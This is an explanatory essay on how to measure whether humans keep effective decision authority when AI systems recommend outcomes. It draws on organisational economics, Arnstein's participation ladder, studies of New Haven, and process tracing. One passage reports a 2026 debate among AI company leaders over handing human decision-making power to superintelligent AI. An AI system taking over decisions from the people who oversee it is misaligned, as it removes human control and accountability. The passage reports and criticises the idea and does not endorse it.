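# Measuring whether humans keep decision authority when institutions use AI

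## What it means to hold a decision

In many public agencies and companies, an artificial intelligence (AI) system scores a case, recommends an outcome or drafts a text, and a person then approves the result. Laws and internal rules often require this approval, which is meant to keep the decision with a human. An outsider can investigate whether it does by asking which outcomes would have been different if the person had not reviewed them.

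In an invented benefits office, software reads every claim for disability support, compares it with past claims and marks the file "grant" or "refuse". An official must then sign each decision letter before it goes out. On Monday she has twenty files. She reads the medical reports, agrees with the software nineteen times and overturns one refusal because the software counted a claimant's two-week job as permanent work. On Friday she has sixty files and a meeting at four, so she signs each one as soon as it comes up on the screen, without reading the reports.

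An archivist who later pulled one correct grant from each day would find the same form, signed by the same official. But Monday's signature was a substantive approval, because it depended on her own assessment and she would have withheld it from a bad proposal. Friday's was a ceremonial approval, because she would have signed almost anything the software put in front of her.

### Formal and effective authority

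In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real (or effective) authority, which belongs to whoever controls the decision, regardless of who signs it. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. Top executives often dominate the board, and they in turn approve projects from their divisions with little scrutiny. Sherry Arnstein had drawn a similar distinction for citizens' committees in 1969, with a ladder of participation on whose lower rungs people can speak but not decide.

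Aghion and Tirole built a small model to show how the two kinds of authority come apart. A superior can approve one of several projects, or none, and a subordinate investigates them and makes a proposal. With probability *E* the superior learns what each project is really worth, at a cost in effort of *g*(*E*). With probability *e* the subordinate learns it. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed superior accepts the proposal of an informed subordinate, which brings her *αB* on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his favourite serves her. Her expected payoff is

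*u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

The middle term is the case in which the superior rubber-stamps a proposal she knows nothing about, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Her approval is reasonable, because she would probably pick something worse if she overruled the proposal. But the subordinate has then made the decision without any right to make it.

In the benefits office, the software produces a recommendation on every file, so *e* in the formula is 1. If the official studies one file in ten, she holds effective authority over a tenth of the decisions. In the other nine tenths, the recommendation stands. If the recommendation matches what she would have chosen after study in 95 percent of files, then 5 percent of the unstudied files, or 4.5 percent of all files, end differently from how she would have decided them. At sixty files a day, this affects two or three claimants daily.

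The formula also gives the benefit of checking a little more, which is *B*(1 − *eα*) before subtracting the effort. This benefit shrinks as the proposer becomes better informed and more closely aligned with the superior. So a sensible official checks less as the software improves, and the remaining errors are less likely to be caught. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and the official faces both on Friday.

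Unlike the subordinate in the model, who has interests of his own such as an easier job or a better career, software that assesses benefit claims has no interests. The preferences that compete with the official's belong to the people who chose the training data, the objective and the score that separates granting a claim from refusing it. When the official loses effective authority, it may therefore pass to a vendor or a more senior manager. In some cases, no one may remember having made a choice.

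### Influence and the stages of a pipeline

An actor's influence is their causal effect on a decision, judged by what would have been decided without them. "Without the official" can mean two things. She could stay at home with nobody replacing her, in which case no letters go out, or a colleague who signs everything could take her place, in which case Friday's letters go out exactly as before.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the terms "gate" and "switch" to describe part of this difference. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and a switch if the process runs by default but the person can stop or redirect it. Someone whose signature is required is a gate, even if signing has become routine. Baum and Laux state that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is causally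 necessary but provides no oversight. An auditor who knows that a person can affect whether a decision is made therefore still knows little about that person's influence on what is decided.

They also discuss a harder case, in which a watcher sees nothing wrong and leaves a process alone. Her watching does not change that output, but she would have intervened if it had been defective. The same applies to Monday's nineteen agreements. A single file therefore cannot show whether the official had influence. An investigator has to ask how she would have responded to a range of proposals, including bad ones.

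Nor is the signature the only place to look. A pipeline is the whole sequence from the choice of cases to the action taken, and people or software can shape the outcome at any of five stages:

- **Agenda.** Suppose the software grants simple claims by itself and sends the official only the doubtful ones, or picks which existing awards she should re-examine. She cannot correct a file that never reaches her. Influence over what reaches the approver is called agenda-setting.
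- **Information.** The screen may show the medical report or a four-line summary of it. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could form the same judgment by independent means from people whose judgment could not have the same content without the system. An official who has only the summary has moved towards the dependent end.
- **Recommendation.** "Refuse" at the top of a file is a starting point, and somebody chose the cut-off that put it there. The official can have influence here as well. If she always rejects refusals based on short-term work, the vendor may drop that rule, and she will then agree with the software more often because it has come round to her. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction.
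- **Approval.** Here it matters how long she has and what a refusal to sign costs her, for instance a written justification for every departure from the recommendation.
- **Appeal.** A claimant can contest the letter. The appeal adds a fresh judgment only if the reviewer looks at more than the same score and summary, and only for claimants who know they can appeal.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase "human in the loop" hides all of this. It suggests a control circuit like that of a remotely operated robot, in which signals go out and return, but most decision systems have no return path. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to find out who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

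### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A ceremonial approval can result from lack of time or from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two usual forms of this bias. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, an official does not look for a missing page because the software did not flag one. In an error of commission, the user acts on bad guidance. For example, an official refuses a claim on the software's advice although the medical report in front of her supports it.

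Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject automated advice in favour of their own judgment even when they have evidence that the advice is more reliable. It can be fatal, as it was in 1988 when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgment instead.

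How often researchers find automation bias depends a good deal on whom they test. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, then a chance to change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. However, the cadets were volunteers answering a survey of about twelve minutes, and Kahn and colleagues call the findings limited. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake or knowledge, such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. Among experts doing tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of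 automation bias was much weaker or absent.

That is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a caseworker with ten years' experience will defer to a score, but it doesn't rule out deference. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The economists' formula suggests the same pattern without relying on psychology. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) also includes the point that officials may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility.

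### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term for the nearest human who gets blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, this person absorbs the moral and legal force of the failure and protects the technical system's reputation.

Her leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the auxiliary pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident far worse. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish does not deny the errors, but she adds that the control room had no direct indicator of the relevant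 water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They controlled the pumps but had wrong information about the water. Elish also notes that managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

The official on Friday is in a similar position. If a newspaper finds that the office refused a dying man, she could be blamed because her name is on the letter.

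### Influence, quality and accountability

Arguments about human review tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether the human influences the outcomes, whether the outcomes are good, and whether a claimant, a court or a parliament can hold someone to account for them.

The crew of the Vincennes had full influence over the decision and made a catastrophic mistake. More generally, Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and co-workers of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and where the AI was already better than the people. If the benefits software is right more often than the official, her careful review on Monday could, on balance, produce more wrong letters than her hasty review on Friday. That would be a reason to ask whether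 she should hold the decision, but it would not change the finding that she held it on Monday.

A person can also be formally accountable for a decision without having any influence over it, as Elish describes. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green's stronger charge that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". European data-protection law gives agencies a motive to include a human, since some of its protections apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing".

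McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, defines control to include both influence and accountability: a person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and must have something to lose by staying silent. The combination makes sense as a standard for institutions to meet, but it is better to measure the parts separately, because one can be missing while the others are present. On Friday the official can still stop a letter and has a job to lose, but she is in no state to detect a problem.

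### Why the question presses now

Staff cuts are pushing agencies towards letting AI act first and report to humans afterwards. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable in our industry or in government". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes his reason, "we just don't have the resources anymore", and his proposal to let the tools "do the work, and then report back to us". His conditions were minimal privileges for the agents, a sound risk-management framework and continuous monitoring. In Baum and Laux's terms, he would give up the gate and keep a switch. Rojas was talking about AI agents and network security, so his remarks are not evidence of how the department decides on benefits. At the same event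 Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences", and favoured keeping humans in the loop.

The budget argument is at least right that review takes labour. If an agency loses half its reviewers but keeps its signature rule, it has lowered *E* without disclosing the change.

A month later, the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing about the same thing on a larger scale. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters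 or cure diseases better than any person. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse.

Rivals had already objected in public. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball had attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will run institutions. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he told a Harvard audience, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). On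 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Amodei rejected the view attributed to him as "absurd". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his post and Axios's reply that it stood by its reporting. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his accusation that rival executives repeat slogans about human control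 "without actually doing anything different in their products". In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called the original framing uncharitable and found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Mowshowitz also argued that the industry's leaders have no better plan than a handover and cover the gap with agreeable phrases.

The view that Mills reported rests on the claim that the machine will decide better. The replies, including Amodei's, rest on who ought to decide. The two camps are close on that question, as Castro notes, but they still differ on where governing ends and completing a task begins. The benefits office falls on that boundary, because marking a file "refuse" is a task, while refusing a citizen disability support is an act of government. On Monday the official governed and the software did a task for her. On Friday the people who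 had set the cut-off governed sixty claimants through her signature. On both days the office followed its rule that a human must sign every letter, which both camps could endorse.

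## Citizen committees in American urban renewal

American planners and political scientists were arguing about ceremonial approval long before benefits offices bought software. They drew their cases from three federal programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. Urban renewal paid cities to buy and clear land that local leaders had labelled as slums, then resell it to developers, businesses and universities. The anti-poverty programme funded local Community Action Agencies and called for the "maximum feasible participation" of the poor. Model Cities paid for plans to rebuild whole neighbourhoods. All three put residents or prominent citizens on committees, which approved many plans that others had written.

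### Arnstein's eight rungs

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Her July 1969 paper *Ladder of Citizen Participation* sorted forms of citizen participation into eight rungs according to how much power residents had over the final plan or programme.

Arnstein calls the two lowest rungs of her ladder "nonparticipation". On the first, manipulation, officials put residents on advisory boards to educate them or to collect their support. Arnstein describes a neighbourhood council whose members signed a proposal for a centre that they thought would house doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists. Nobody told them that the centre, at $2 million a year, would only refer people to the same agencies across town. Once it opened, those agencies refused to talk to residents who had no pink slip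 from the centre. On the second rung, therapy, officials treat the participants as the problem. A hospital doctor told a father in Pennsylvania to take his sick baby home and feed it sugar water, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to his Community Action Agency, its board invited him to child-care sessions.

The next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) are degrees of tokenism, in which people are informed or heard but others make the decision.

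Informing is a one-way flow of information from officials to residents. In Providence, Rhode Island, a group of elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. Their neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When black members pointed this out, a city official gave a long technical answer about land costs. Most of the residents did not understand it, but the group endorsed the plan. Federal observers at the meeting could see that the same money would have allowed a fairer split.

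Consultation invites opinions, but both meetings and surveys can be empty exercises. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about 300 mostly hostile residents wanted to know why they had had no part in drafting a Model Cities proposal. The director of the local agency asked for a show of hands on each component, starting with whether they wanted a health clinic. An observer thought it "a little like asking who favors motherhood". In survey after survey, poor mothers said they wanted playgrounds most, but few knew what else they could have asked for. Arnstein thinks they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible.

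Residents hold real power only on the top three rungs of the ladder. In a partnership, they and the officials negotiate rules that neither side can change alone. In Philadelphia, officials called a hasty meeting and asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages. The leaders threatened a protest, got a couple of weeks to read it, and wrote a new section on citizen participation, which the city sent to HUD word for word. Their council gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and could hold back any plan until the city had negotiated their differences with it.

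With delegated power, residents have the dominant say over a programme. New Haven's Hill neighbourhood reached this rung after years of empty consultation. Its own corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and held eleven of twenty-one board seats. Under citizen control, the highest rung, residents run an institution and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it. Arnstein found examples among farm cooperatives and neighbourhood companies but none in Model Cities, because city councils kept final approval.

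### Advice without the right to decide

Arnstein counts informing, consultation and placation as tokenism because none of them assures residents that officials will act on their views. Consultation can still change a plan. In Denver, planners intended to teach residents to be better consumers because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. The residents' influence depended on the planners' willingness to listen.

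Placation, the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, is the hardest to judge because people begin to have some regular influence at this level. A typical method is to give a few hand-picked poor people seats on a school board or housing authority where the established members can outvote them. Another is to let residents advise or plan indefinitely while officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. Arnstein placed the vast majority of Model Cities programmes on this rung or below it.

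Arnstein traces this to the programme's rules. All the money passed through city councils, which had a final veto. HUD required only that citizens have "clear and direct access to the decisionmaking process", and many mayors took this as permission to keep citizens in an advisory role. An alarming number of cities, in her view, set up "policy boards" of citizens that made little or no policy.

HUD staff looked into the programme in the summer of 1968 and found that residents were not getting enough information to review the plans. Some had not received copies of HUD's official material. OSTI, a private firm that trained residents in the north-east, reported in February 1969 that city planners did the actual planning while citizens acted as watchdogs and finally as a "rubber stamp". In some places residents had direct responsibility for writing the plans, which was the formal authority that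 Arnstein wanted for them, but they still had little effective authority. OSTI found that they had too little time and too few independent experts to produce anything except very traditional proposals.

### Counting decisions in New Haven

In *Who Governs?*, Dahl (1961) studied New Haven to find out who rules a city where nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge and access to officials are unequal. He reconstructed particular decisions on party nominations, public schools and urban renewal, and recorded who had successfully initiated proposals and who had vetoed them. He used these successes to measure direct influence.

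On this measure, a few people had most of the influence in each area, with little overlap between areas. Neither business leaders nor the social elite dominated any of the three. In urban renewal, Dahl gave most of the credit to Richard Lee, who became mayor in 1954, and to Lee's aides.

Lee had promised voters a Citizens Action Commission, and he filled it with bankers, industrialists, union leaders and other prominent citizens. If wealthy people secretly ran the city, their influence would probably have been visible there. But Dahl found that, apart from a few trivial instances, the members never initiated, opposed, vetoed or altered a proposal that Lee and his development administrator, Edward Logue, brought to them.

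He nevertheless thought the commission mattered, for two reasons. One was the effect of its endorsements on everybody else. City Ethics' *Winter Reading*, an essay on the book, quotes his view that regular approval made the programme look nonpartisan, blunted partisan attacks and "inhibited criticisms of even the most daring and ambitious parts". A ceremonial approval can thus protect a decision from challenge without changing its content. The hurried benefits official's signature may similarly discourage a claimant from appealing.

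Dahl's other reason was anticipated reactions. He thought the members always approved the proposals less because Lee persuaded them than because he was skilled at judging beforehand what their beliefs and commitments would let them accept. Lee's administration then shaped its proposals to fit. Members can influence a plan this way even if the minutes contain no record of it. Dahl extended the idea to the whole city, where elected leaders keep the "real or imagined preferences" of voters in mind and each leader is guided partly by what he thinks the others will find acceptable.

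This argument can explain any run of approvals, including one by a committee that would have accepted anything. Dahl saw part of this problem. Leaders also shape the preferences they are supposed to anticipate, and he doubted that direct evidence could settle which way the influence ran. Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, points out that much of Dahl's account depends on a consensus about fundamentals among the city's major groups. If Lee and the commission wanted the same things, he had no need to hold anything back.

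Lee's beliefs about what the members would refuse are still relevant evidence. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of Dahl's book, makes the general point that convictions about what might happen are legitimate data in the study of power. Beliefs recorded at the time are better data, because a mayor looking back has a reputation to protect. Who sits on the board also matters. City Ethics argues that politicians have to reckon with members who know the subject and feel strongly about it, whereas members without knowledge or strong feelings tend to accept poor solutions presented with confidence.

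### Questions that never reach the committee

A year after Dahl's book, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz published *Two Faces of Power*. They argued that counting decisions shows only one face of power, who wins when an issue comes up. The other is the ability of powerful people to confine public debate to issues that are safe for them. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits in silence, so the minutes record neither a proposal nor a defeat. They recommended that researchers ask whom the existing rules favour and which grievances those rules keep out before studying who wins the open disputes.

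In Dahl's account of the commission, the proposer avoids proposals that the approver would probably refuse. Bachrach and Baratz were concerned with agenda-setting, which can leave the approver with nothing important to refuse. Petras (1970), in *Aseptic Neutrality*, similarly complained that the New Haven study examined issues that government officials decide, and so passed over jobs and income, which concerned most residents more and which private companies largely controlled.

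Evidence of things that did not happen is hard to find, but archives can help. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff used local records, new interviews and the transcripts of Dahl's interviews, which Dahl had let him read. Dahl had studied eight decisions about schools, including an eye-testing programme and more money for libraries, and found that school officials and the mayor were mainly behind them. Domhoff looked at the budget they had to work within. A Board of Finance, whose members came overwhelmingly from business, prepared spending estimates that the elected aldermen could cut but not increase. He concludes that business had a "hammerlock" on the schools, which is too strong because the mayor appointed the board. But a tally of the eight decisions would miss the limit on spending.

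Domhoff's evidence on urban renewal is more damaging to Dahl. In 1941 a planning commission led by a telephone executive hired a team to draw up a plan for the city. The team's 1943 report marked Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood between Yale University and its medical school, for institutional use. A year later, a well-connected architect recommended removing most of the ordinary housing there. According to Domhoff, the first renewal project carried out those recommendations a decade later.

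Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven: More Details*, a supplement to his article, adds the minutes of a meeting on 19 November 1953, soon after Lee's election. Lee told leaders of the Chamber of Commerce that he agreed with their renewal programme. He proposed a large citizens' committee whose chief purpose would be to "act as a public relations media to sell the program". Ten of the commission's eighteen original members belonged to the Chamber, and its chairman was a former Chamber president. One businessman told Dahl that the critical decisions came before the programme officially started, and added, "I don't think the public realized that they were being made".

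If Domhoff is right, many members had no reason to veto the proposals, because their own association had been promoting the same programme for years. They had used their influence before the commission existed. An investigator who attended every commission meeting would have seen bankers acting passively and wrongly concluded that they lacked influence.

The plans and the minutes date from before Lee took office, which supports Domhoff's account well. His causal claims are less secure. In July 1950 the Chamber urged the then mayor to create a redevelopment agency, and when the aldermen created one, the Chamber took the credit in its newsletter. But other people were pressing for the agency too, and Domhoff himself calls it futile to trace the initiative to one person. Because business leaders did not protest, he infers that they accepted the commission's public-relations role. This inference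 has the same weakness as treating an unbroken run of approvals as evidence of consent. He also grants that Lee and his aides did essential work in coordinating the programme.

An episode from 1957 shows another limit of counting decisions. Yale wanted to build apartments on the Oak Street land but lost the auction to an outside developer, which a tally would record as a defeat. Yale's president told Dahl that "we've won two-thirds of the battle anyway", because the apartments would go up and Yale would avoid the trouble of building them. A researcher measuring preference attainment, which compares the outcome with what Yale had wanted, would record at least a partial success.

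### What a veto rate near zero can mean

The ambiguity is easy to express in a formula. Suppose that a share *b* of the proposals that reach an approver are bad, that the approver rejects a share *c* of those, and that she never rejects a good one. Her veto rate is then

*v* = *b* × *c*

A veto rate of 1 percent could come from an approver who stops every bad proposal when 1 percent of proposals are bad, or from one who stops only 2 percent of bad proposals when half are bad. If the proposals come from software, *v* is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the human changes or rejects, and *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the human stops or corrects. In an empty ritual, *c* is close to zero. Under a feared veto, *c* is high, and the proposer responds by keeping *b*, the share of proposals that are bad, close to zero. Both cases produce a low *v*, and the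 record of approvals gives only *v*, so it can't distinguish them.

New Haven suggests two further explanations, shared beliefs and an earlier decision. Each would leave different traces outside the approval record.

| Explanation for few or no vetoes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Empty ritual | Bad proposals go through. Proposals stay the same when a lax approver replaces a strict one. |
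| Feared veto | Drafts change, or disappear, after someone predicts an objection. Worse proposals arrive once a strict approver has left. |
| Shared beliefs | Proposer and approver stated the same preferences independently, before either had heard from the other. |
| Earlier decision | Plans, minutes or letters settle the matter before it reaches the approver. |

The explanations can be true together, for instance when a mayor and a committee agree on most things and he drops the few proposals they would resist. The most useful documents are therefore the successive dated versions of a proposal and any notes on why one replaced another. Philadelphia had both versions of its section on participation, so anyone could see what the residents had changed. In New Haven, Logue told Dahl that the commission's chairman had been "thoroughly involved" in a later downtown project and that several bankers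 had known about it early. This shows that Logue's side talked to them in advance, but not that anything they said changed the project. To establish that, an investigator would have to follow the project from draft to draft and test each step against the documents, as in process tracing.

A mayor can learn over lunch what a banker will not accept and adjust his proposals, but software that marks benefit claims adapts to officials' refusals only if somebody retrains it on them or rewrites its rules. If an agency attributes its low override rate to the system having adapted to its staff, an auditor can ask when those changes were made and which refusals prompted them. If there were no such changes, the staff's refusals have not shaped the recommendations since the system arrived. The system may still be accurate, or its developers may have guessed at the start what officials would tolerate,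 but the agency would need separate evidence for each claim.

### From residents to officials

Arnstein called her ladder a simplification and meant it to provoke. She acknowledged that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that the same practice can occur on any of them. For example, a city may hire poor residents for their knowledge or to keep them quiet. A committee can also gain power that its neighbours do not share. HUD's staff found that the residents who took part in Model Cities came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed or the very poor.

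A more basic criticism is that the ladder puts formal power and actual influence on one scale. Denver's residents changed a plan although they were on the consultation rung, while some residents in OSTI's report were responsible for whole plans and changed little.

Later critics also dispute that higher rungs are better. In *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement* (2006), a paper on patients and health services, Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum argued that Arnstein's emphasis on power overlooks the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring, and that for some patients taking part is itself the goal. Arnstein herself listed several arguments against full community control, including higher costs and conflict with professional standards, and said they were "not to be taken lightly". The case against unlimited control is even clearer in a benefits office, where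 claimants are entitled to a decision under the law and an official who could refuse anyone at will would be a danger to them.

AI researchers have mostly applied the ladder to the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, based a 2021 framework on it, about how much say people should have over the use of data about them. That is close to Arnstein's own question, since members of the public usually start without a right to decide. The official who signs benefit letters already has that right, so she would stand near the top of Arnstein's original ladder even on days when she reads none of the letters.

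The rungs have to measure effective authority to place her properly. She also needs a separate rung for each stage of the pipeline, and the right rung at each stage depends on what the law requires of her. Suppose she reads the files and can reverse any refusal, but can only send comments to the people who choose the cut-off score. She then has delegated power over individual letters but only consultation on the rule behind them.

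## Five ways to measure who influenced a policy

Unlike the bankers on New Haven's commission, lobbyists and expert advisers have no vote. They can influence a policy only through the people who decide it, and the same is true of software that recommends a decision. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) reviews three methods for detecting such influence in the European Union (EU): process tracing, surveys of attributed influence and preference attainment. *Studying expert influence* (Christensen 2022) applies these methods to scientists, advisory councils and expert agencies, and adds text reuse analysis and citation analysis.

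Both define influence as the ability to shape a decision to match one's preferences. This is narrower than having a causal effect. If an adviser's arrogant report provokes a minister into doing the opposite of what it recommends, the adviser has affected the decision but has no influence in this sense. The definition suits lobbyists, who usually know what they want, but it is hard to apply to software.

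### Tracing a decision step by step

In process tracing, an investigator follows a single decision from the adviser's wishes to the final text. According to Christensen, the investigator should establish what the adviser and everyone else wanted at the start, whether the adviser had access to the decision-makers, what he urged them to do, how they responded, and how closely the decision matches his advice. The evidence comes from documents and interviews.

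Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles's research on the role of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of chief executives founded in 1983, in the Single European Act. This 1986 treaty helped turn the European Community, the EU's forerunner, into a single market. The member states had abolished tariffs among themselves by 1968, but differing national standards and customs paperwork still kept their markets apart. *Setting the Agenda for a New Europe* (Cowles 1995) argues that the Round Table largely set the agenda for the single market.

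A conference paper from the same year, Cowles's *The ‘Business’ of Agenda-Setting in the European Union*, describes the steps. In 1983 members of the Round Table met President François Mitterrand's top aides in their offices and homes, and that September Mitterrand decided to relaunch the Community with an industrial initiative. In January 1985 Wisse Dekker, head of the Dutch electronics company Philips, presented a plan called "Europe 1990", which covered border formalities, public purchasing, technical standards and taxes. Six months later the European Commission, which proposes Community laws, published its own programme for completing the market by 1992. Before government leaders met in Luxembourg to vote on the Act, Dekker organised a telex in which more than thirty chief executives told them to decide one way or the other. Cowles reads it as an explicit threat to invest elsewhere.

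Dür points out that Cowles relied on the Round Table's access, the resemblance between its ideas and the decisions, and the timing. All three would look much the same if the governments had wanted a single market anyway. Cowles concedes that there is no evidence that the telex directly influenced the vote.

Private papers that became available later fill one of the gaps. Harryvan (2020), in *The Single Market Project as a Response to Globalisation*, found that Jacques Delors, the Commission's new president, received a copy of the Philips plan a few days before Dekker presented it. On 8 January Delors quoted from it at length to a meeting of employers, according to a letter that Philips's Brussels representative wrote the next day. On 14 January he told the European Parliament that the Commission would aim for a fully unified market by 1992. This is much better evidence of influence than a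 resemblance between two texts, although the representative had led the team that wrote the plan and was reporting to his own boss.

But the plan may have reached people who already agreed with it. Delors had offered the governments several ways to revive the Community, from common defence to monetary union, and Ballor reports in *Market Making as Crisis Management* that only market integration won unanimous approval. Harryvan sides with Cowles but also recounts an objection from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik. Moravcsik explained the Act by the governments' own preferences and bargaining, and thought the Round Table was mainly busy with infrastructure such as the Channel Tunnel.

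It is also unclear who was using whom. A Commission member had encouraged the executives to set up the Round Table, and *Business Forums and Industrial Policy* describes an earlier round table that policymakers organised to get advice from business leaders. Cowles adds that the Commission's unelected officials gained a constituency when chief executives appeared beside them in public. Mayor Lee had wanted much the same from his bankers. Philips and the Round Table very probably shaped the programme's content, but the governments might well have agreed on some kind of single market without them.

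The order of events matters in a trace, but it can be uncertain even in well-documented cases. Cowles connects the telex to the Luxembourg summit of December 1985, but Harryvan dates the telex to late June. If it was sent in June, it could have affected the whole negotiation, rather than only the last days. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, warns against concentrating on the moment of decision and the reasons people gave for it. Anyone who studied only the Luxembourg meeting would have missed a plan Dekker had first shown to experts more than a year earlier.

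Dür describes several other weaknesses of the method. Investigators who insist on evidence for every link may mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of influence, especially if the lobbying happened in private. They also have no standard for what counts as a lot of influence. A group of oil companies opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills, and the fund was never set up, yet a case study judged the group not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential. Because tracing a decision takes so much work, researchers trace few and tend to choose ones that caused a public fight. In *A New Statecraft?*, Moravcsik (1998) complained that studies of how officials of international organisations sway negotiations tend to be "anecdotal, atheoretical, and uncontrolled".

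### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracers classify evidence by how finding it, or looking and not finding it, would affect a claim. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains the four standard tests. A straw in the wind makes a claim slightly more or less plausible. A true claim must pass a hoop test, so failing it eliminates the claim, but false claims can pass too. A smoking gun confirms a claim, but its absence weakens the claim only slightly because many true claims leave no such evidence. A doubly decisive test confirms one claim and eliminates its rivals.

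Suppose an official signs an order to close a local benefits office, as an outside consultant had recommended. We want to test whether the consultant made the decision, meaning that the official would have kept the office open without his report.

| Test | What the investigator looks for | If she finds it | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The consultant met the official twice that month. | The claim gains a little. | The claim loses a little. |
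| Hoop | The official read the report before she made up her mind. | The claim survives. | The claim fails. |
| Smoking gun | The official wrote on the file at the time that the report had changed her mind. | The claim is close to certain. | The claim loses a little more. |
| Doubly decisive | The official recorded "keep open" just before reading the report and "close" just after, and learned nothing else in between. | The claim holds and its rival fails. | If both entries read "close", the claim fails. |

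The Round Table's access to Mitterrand's aides is "straw in the wind" evidence, which suggests influence but doesn't establish it. The claim that the Philips plan shaped the Commission's programme passes a "hoop test", which is necessary but not sufficient to support the claim, because Delors had the plan before the programme. A cabinet minute recording that the threat in the telex had changed a government's vote would be a "smoking gun", or strong evidence of influence.

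The same clue can serve as different tests for different claims. Collier uses the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone drugs a stable boy with opium hidden in a curry before a racehorse's trainer dies. Only the trainer's household could have introduced the curry. This fact is a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began in the household, and a failed hoop test for the claim that an outsider, Simpson, was the killer. A single test rarely settles everything in social science, so investigators usually have to work as Holmes did when he eliminated the other suspects and combined several weaker clues to show that the horse killed the trainer.

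### Putting numbers on the evidence

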